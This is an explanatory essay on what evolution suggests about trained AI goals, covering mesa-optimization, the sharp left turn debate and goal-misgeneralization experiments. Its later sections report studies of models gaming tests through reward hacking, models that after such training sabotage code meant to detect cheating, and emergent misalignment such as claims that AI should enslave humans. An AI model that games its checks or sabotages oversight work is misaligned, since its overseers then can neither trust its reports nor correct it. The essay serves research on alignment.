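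Patel had raised Pope's argument that people had modern brains about 60,000 years ago but didn't farm until about 10,000 years ago, and had to build up ways of passing on knowledge in between. Pope argued that AI developers can skip this step, because a new model can train on the same text as the previous model, or on the previous model's output. Karpathy answered "yes and no". In Pope's argument, developers pass on the knowledge, whereas Karpathy was looking for models that build up a record for their own purposes.

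Accumulation can be easy to see among people. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* uses the example of the nanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which improvements are publicly recorded. In October 2024 a single contribution, a training method called Muon, cut the time by 21%. To find similar accumulation among models, researchers have to let each generation leave something for the next, then check whether later generations keep improving.

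*Language and Experience* (2025) tested agents on ten games. In each game, agents played and then left a written message for the next generation, for ten generations. All the later generations did better than the first. But on a normalised measure of performance, their advantage over the first ranged only from 0.44 to 0.57, so the second generation already had at least three-quarters of the largest gain. The messages clearly passed on something useful, but they didn't produce a long run of improvement. In two games, later generations sometimes did worse than earlier ones. These games had more than one good strategy, and a message that described only one could discourage the next generation from trying another.

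Selection doesn't always bring improvement over generations. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) summarises a 2024 experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which agents could give resources to one another. After each generation, the better-scoring half survived, and new agents wrote their own strategies after reading advice from the survivors. Over ten generations, agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more cooperative, those built on Gemini 1.5 didn't do so reliably, and those built on GPT-4o became less cooperative.

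The survivors' success may not explain these trends. Suppose a model tends to give slightly more than the example it reads, so that each generation gives away two percentage points more than the one before. By the tenth generation, giving has risen by 18 points, and it would have risen just as much if the survivors had been chosen at random. Biologists call this *mutation bias*. The market study therefore adds a neutral condition, which shows how far strategies move without selection.

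Checking seems to matter more than copying. In *The Ratchet Effect in Silico*, Zhuang (2025) let a group of small models solve mathematical problems, check one another's solutions and store the ones that passed in a shared memory. The models' average scores rose by 8.8 to 18.9 points, depending on the test, and removing parts of the system showed that checking contributed most. This fits Rogers's model, in which unchecked imitation brings a population no lasting benefit. But Zhuang also trained the models on the stored solutions, so part of what accumulated was in the weights, whereas in the sales script example all of it was in the folder.

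*TerraLingua* (2026) gave its agents a simulated world in which they could make artefacts and leave them for others. Agents extended earlier artefacts over long lines of descent and set up rules and institutions only when the environment was stable, they faced some pressure to survive, and each agent was limited in what it could do alone. Otherwise the societies collapsed or stopped building on earlier work, however capable the underlying model was.

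## What can evolution tell us about the goals of trained models?

Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, yet few people today try to leave as many as they can. Many use contraception or choose not to have children. Some researchers take this as a warning about AI. Developers train language models to meet a standard, such as high scores from human raters, but the models might likewise end up pursuing something else. This argument uses evolution to predict what models will aim at, whereas the comparisons so far have mostly concerned what they can do.

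### From fitness to unintended goals

The best-known version comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which distinguishes what a system was optimised for from what the system itself optimises for. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because a designer chose a shape that does so, but the cap doesn't search for ways to hold water. A route planner does search, because it compares possible routes by a criterion such as travel time. Training might produce a network that searches in this way. The paper calls such a network a *mesa-optimizer*, and an animal that is Popperian in the strong sense comes close to being one. Developers choose the criterion used in training, but nobody writes down the criterion a mesa-optimizer uses in its own search.

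The argument has four steps:

1. Natural selection judged our ancestors by one standard, roughly how many copies of their genes they passed on.
2. It produced people who want food, company, status and freedom from pain, and who pursue these even when this leaves them with fewer children.
3. Training also judges a network by a standard, and it checks what the network does rather than why.
4. A trained network may therefore pursue something that merely accompanied success in training, and keep pursuing it when the two come apart.

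For example, suppose an agent gets a reward for reaching a door in a maze, and every door in training is red. An agent that looks for doors and one that looks for red things earn the same reward, so the reward can't favour either. In a building with blue doors and red vases, the first agent goes to the doors and the second to the vases. The second agent finds its way through the new building as skilfully as the first, but it has the wrong goal.

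Natural selection favoured drives that stand in for the goal of spreading genes, much like Campbell's vicarious selectors, because they require less reasoning. People who cared only about spreading their genes would have to work out that eating and making friends would help. A child would have to realise that stubbing its toe slightly reduces its chance of having children twenty years later, whereas disliking pain leads to much the same behaviour without that calculation.

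Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a stronger argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online companion to the book, points out that squirrels' ancestors had to survive winters before any of them had a brain that could plan for one, and that an urge to hide nuts was enough. Beavers plug holes where they hear running water and ignore visible leaks that engineers have made silent. Yudkowsky and Soares think that gradient descent also strengthens whatever improves the score soonest, and that a superintelligent AI trained this way would probably want things that are worthless to us. They argue that human extinction would be a side effect. The four steps show only that a network may acquire an unintended goal, so this conclusion needs a further argument about which goals training makes likely.

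They suggest that language models flatter people because of a shallow drive of this kind. But if raters gave flattering answers higher scores, a model that flatters has learned what its training rewarded, and the mistake was in the standard. Hubinger and colleagues call matching the standard to the developers' intention *outer alignment*, and matching the network's own goal to the standard *inner alignment*. The evolutionary argument is about inner alignment.

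Critics also dispute the first step of the argument. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* objects that evolution isn't a person and has no goals, though it allows that one could rebuild the argument by treating evolution as a loss function. Kaj Sotala's *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023) argues that evolution never shaped the human mind towards wanting descendants as directly as rewards consistently shaped the Go program AlphaGo towards winning positions. On this account, evolution gave people various motivations that helped at the time, so their other desires aren't the result of a failed attempt to instil one goal.

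### The taste for sugar, twice

The argument also depends on which layer of the hierarchy we compare training to, as the taste for sugar shows.

If training is like evolution, reproduction corresponds to the standard that models are trained to meet. Human ancestors who enjoyed ripe fruit got more energy and left more children. Genes could build a sensor for sugar much more easily than a concept of nutrition, so people inherited a liking for sweetness. This worked well until people learned to make soft drinks. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that a small difference between what people pursued and what helped them became a big one after "a technological upgrade".

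If training is like learning during life, the standard is the brain's own reward signal, such as the one that responds to sweetness when a person is hungry. Children aren't born wanting ice cream, but come to want it after they taste it and the signal responds. They have learned to want something that triggers the signal, so nothing has gone wrong at this level, even if ice cream is bad for their teeth.

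| | Training as evolution | Training as lifetime learning |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Number of descendants | Innate reward, such as sweetness |
| What changes | Genes, over generations | Connections in one brain |
| What results | An inborn liking for sweetness | A desire for ice cream |
| Does the result fit the standard? | Less well since soft drinks | Yes |
| Example of a gap | Eating sweets at the expense of health | Refusing a drug that would be very rewarding |

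The last row shows that learned values can also differ from the signal they were learned from. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes points out that he doesn't want to take cocaine, although people find it highly rewarding. Similarly, a language model that has learned to value honesty might turn down a chance to earn reward by cheating, but one that has learned a harmful goal might hold on to it just as firmly.

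Pope argues that human evolution isn't an example of a trained system misbehaving in a new environment, because ancient and modern people are separate "training runs", each starting with a new brain. No one learned to eat on the prehistoric savannah and then had to adapt to supermarkets. A closer example would be someone who learned to finish every meal as a child in a poor village and still does so in a city where the portions are much larger.

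Byrnes had already proposed a different analogy in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021). He compares the genome to the code that developers write, lifetime learning to training, and an adult's thinking to the trained program. Natural selection corresponds to the developers' design work, much as Patel suggested. This is a better description of how language models learn than the evolutionary analogy, because training directly changes the network that later produces the answers, as experience changes a brain.

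### What evolution could not correct

Evolution influenced what people value only indirectly, by shaping a genome that builds a learning brain. If a child was learning to love something useless for reproduction, evolution could not correct this as it happened. Developers, by contrast, can examine a model during training, change the rewards and train it again.

Evolution also couldn't easily have made people care about their genes, because no ancestral human knew that genes existed, and selection can't favour people who care about an idea that nobody has. Hubinger and colleagues note that the genome would have had to encode a ready-made concept of DNA, which would take far more space than encoding a link between sugar and pleasure.

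A language model, by contrast, is trained on many descriptions of what people want before its reward training begins, so the goal its developers intend is at least available for reward training to strengthen. Reward training might still strengthen a different goal, just as an agent might know what a door is and still look for red things instead.

*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, argues that training a model for a particular task is more like selective breeding than natural selection. In a Soviet experiment that began in 1959, Dmitri Belyaev and Lyudmila Trut bred the tamest foxes of each generation. By the tenth generation, 18% of the pups were eager for human contact. Breeders can choose a trait, watch the results and change their methods, and Belyaev and Trut got the tameness they selected for. Like people who train models,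 they could judge only by behaviour, but a fox is unlikely to work out what the breeder is looking for and fake it.

### The sharp left turn

Soares's *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) uses human history to predict a "sharp left turn". Soares expects that AI systems will at some point start to work very well in areas far beyond their training, and that their alignment will not carry over with their abilities. Humans went to the Moon without having been selected for rocket engineering, and the same intelligence let them invent contraception.

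In a passage that Byrnes quotes, Yudkowsky explains why an agent might learn accurate beliefs but not the goals its developers intended. A false belief leads to failed predictions, so the agent can discover the mistake, but an unintended goal need not cause any failure that the agent would notice.

Pope thinks the human leap had a cause that doesn't apply to AI, which is that culture saved learning that would otherwise have died with each generation. Suppose a brain changes twice a second and a generation lasts 20 years. A single brain then makes

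2 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 20 = about 1.26 billion

changes while natural selection takes one step. Once culture passes on even one ten-thousandth of what people learn, knowledge accumulates about 126,000 times as fast as through the genes. (Pope rounds this to 100,000.) The inputs are guesses, and the calculation treats one change in a brain as equal to one generation of selection. But even if the answer is a thousand times too high, culture would still be more than 100 times as fast.

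Developers can't make a comparable gain by preserving learning that was previously wasted, because they already put most of their computing into training the network itself. To repeat the human leap for the same reasons, Pope says, they would have to build an inner learner whose own standard didn't include human values, give it about a billion times as much optimisation as the outer process, and let it run unsupervised. He compares this to a car company using landmines as hubcaps, whose explosions would teach other carmakers little about safety.

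*We don't understand what happened with culture enough* (2023) calls part of this history misleading because it overlooks social learning in other animals. Pope writes that they can pass information to the next generation only through their genes. He could accept this correction and still say that the leap came from culture that accumulates, but he would then need to explain why such culture is so rare.

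Byrnes thinks Pope leaves out two things that accumulation needs. Besides passing on ideas, people judge which ones make sense and build on those. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics. Building on ideas, judging them and passing them on correspond to variation, selection and retention in Campbell's scheme. Byrnes argues that anything that can do all three in every field will keep changing its own circumstances, as people did when they invented ice cream and video games. It will then pursue its goals in situations that its training never covered.

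In January 2025 Byrnes thought that no publicly available model could do this to any significant degree. Since then, AI systems have solved famous open problems in mathematics and built on one another's programs, usually where an automatic check can select among attempts. So their abilities now go well beyond their training text, at least in mathematics, and alignment methods haven't all failed at once. This is some evidence against a sharp turn, but not strong evidence, because proving a theorem hardly changes a model's circumstances, and Soares was writing about systems that can reshape the world.

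AI may also be moving closer to Pope's conditions. In the comments on Pope's essay, one reader asks whether a model that reasons at length before answering already meets them. Another replies that training can respond to the reasoning the model wrote, whereas evolution couldn't use anything an animal saw or thought. The model also begins each problem with everything it has learned from people, unlike a newborn brain.

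Beren Millidge argues that alignment should carry over further than abilities, because knowing what you want is usually easier than knowing how to get it. Most people don't know how to create a plague, but they know they oppose it. A model could likewise learn to oppose things that nobody can yet do. Byrnes agrees that this would work if the model's motivation were robust, but doubts that the motivation would survive repeated changes in what the model understands and can do.

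### What one example can show

Hubinger and colleagues anticipated some of this criticism. In a footnote, they call evolution "an evocative analogy (and, to some extent, an existence proof)" and say they don't expect it to survive intense scrutiny. An existence proof needs only one case, and none of Pope's objections refutes this one. If selection by one standard produced people who want other things, then knowing the standard isn't enough to know a trained system's goals.

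They do affect how likely the same outcome is in AI. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023) argues that fully explaining one development in human history is no reason to stop citing evolution, since the same standard would rule out most arguments from past cases. That is fair, but a past case is weaker evidence about a new one when we know the new one lacks its cause. If someone caught malaria in a swamp, we know that swamps can be dangerous, but we learn little about the risk in a swamp without mosquitoes.

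A better reply is that the worry doesn't depend on the comparison with evolution. Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training, and replaces it with a story about an imaginary designer called Ev, who designs the human brain 100,000 years ago and wants people to have many descendants. She gives them a way of learning and innate rewards, such as sweetness and relief from pain, and tests the design in Africa until it works. When she returns in 2025, people are taking drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them and exploring imaginary landscapes on screens. The rewards still work as she designed them, but she could hardly have foreseen the results.

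Ev chose the rewards and left the learning to each brain, so this is a comparison with lifetime learning. It suggests that developers may be surprised by the goals a model develops, even if they completely understand its rewards. That surprise needn't be disastrous. Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace have argued that humans are still doing quite well by evolution's standard, since they haven't died out and most still want children. Developers can also check on a model every day, whereas Ev stayed away for 100,000 years. Byrnes considers this an important difference, but doubts that people will be able to keep up with an AI that is constantly working out things they don't understand.

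### Experiments on trained models

Researchers can now test for unintended goals directly. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a network to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the network often ran past it to the right end, avoiding obstacles as skilfully as before. This is a real case of the red doors example. Moving the coin in a small percentage of the training levels made the mistake much rarer, because running to the end no longer always earned the reward.

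Later that year Rohin Shah and colleagues at DeepMind described an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. In training, it could follow an expert that knew the order. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following and received repeated penalties. In both experiments the reward was correct, but the network learned the wrong goal from it. These were small networks that had not been trained on any text about what people want, so the results are weak evidence of how often this happens in language models.

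Work on language models has concentrated on reward hacking, in which the reward itself is faulty. For example, a model asked to write a program that passes some tests may change the tests instead. Researchers want to know whether a model that learns to do this also misbehaves elsewhere.

In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior can make it behave badly in other ways. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the user hadn't asked for. The model then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. It did so about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions. Fine-tuning on the same code had no such effect when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

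Training on reward-hacking doesn't always change other behaviour so visibly. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compared a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on examples of reward-hacking with one fine-tuned on examples without it. Both scored 0% on the main test for harmful answers, but a pattern of internal activity that the researchers associate with a "toxic persona" was stronger in the version that had learned to hack. Behavioural tests can therefore miss internal changes, although a stronger internal pattern isn't the same as a harmful goal.

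In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found a much larger effect. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then rewarded it for succeeding at tasks from Anthropic's training where those tricks worked. After learning to cheat, the model also did harmful things that nobody had rewarded. When they asked it to help with research on detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Further fine-tuning on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversation, but not in some of the programming tasks.

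When the instructions during training said that cheating was acceptable, the model cheated just as much but mostly didn't misbehave elsewhere. The actions and rewards were the same with or without this instruction, but the instruction changed what cheating implied about the kind of assistant the model was.

The evolutionary argument gives no reason to expect this, since a gene that makes a bird steal food spreads at the same rate whether or not the other birds mind. Upbringing is a better comparison, because a child who learns to bluff at cards, where everyone accepts it, doesn't usually become a liar. The effect probably depends on what the model learned in pretraining about the people who do such things.

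Researchers have also begun to measure which goals training favours. Højmark and colleagues found that later versions of o3 sided more with their grader, and van der Weij and colleagues are developing a theory of which traits spread. Such evidence is more useful than the evolutionary analogy for predicting how a particular model will behave, because it comes from the same kind of training.

The analogy still draws attention to a possibility these experiments barely test, that AI systems might change their own surroundings. Langosco and colleagues moved a coin, and MacDiarmid and colleagues gave their model new tasks, so in both cases the researchers chose the new situation. People created soft drinks and contraception themselves, over many generations. Nobody has yet run an experiment in which AI systems change their own surroundings to that extent.
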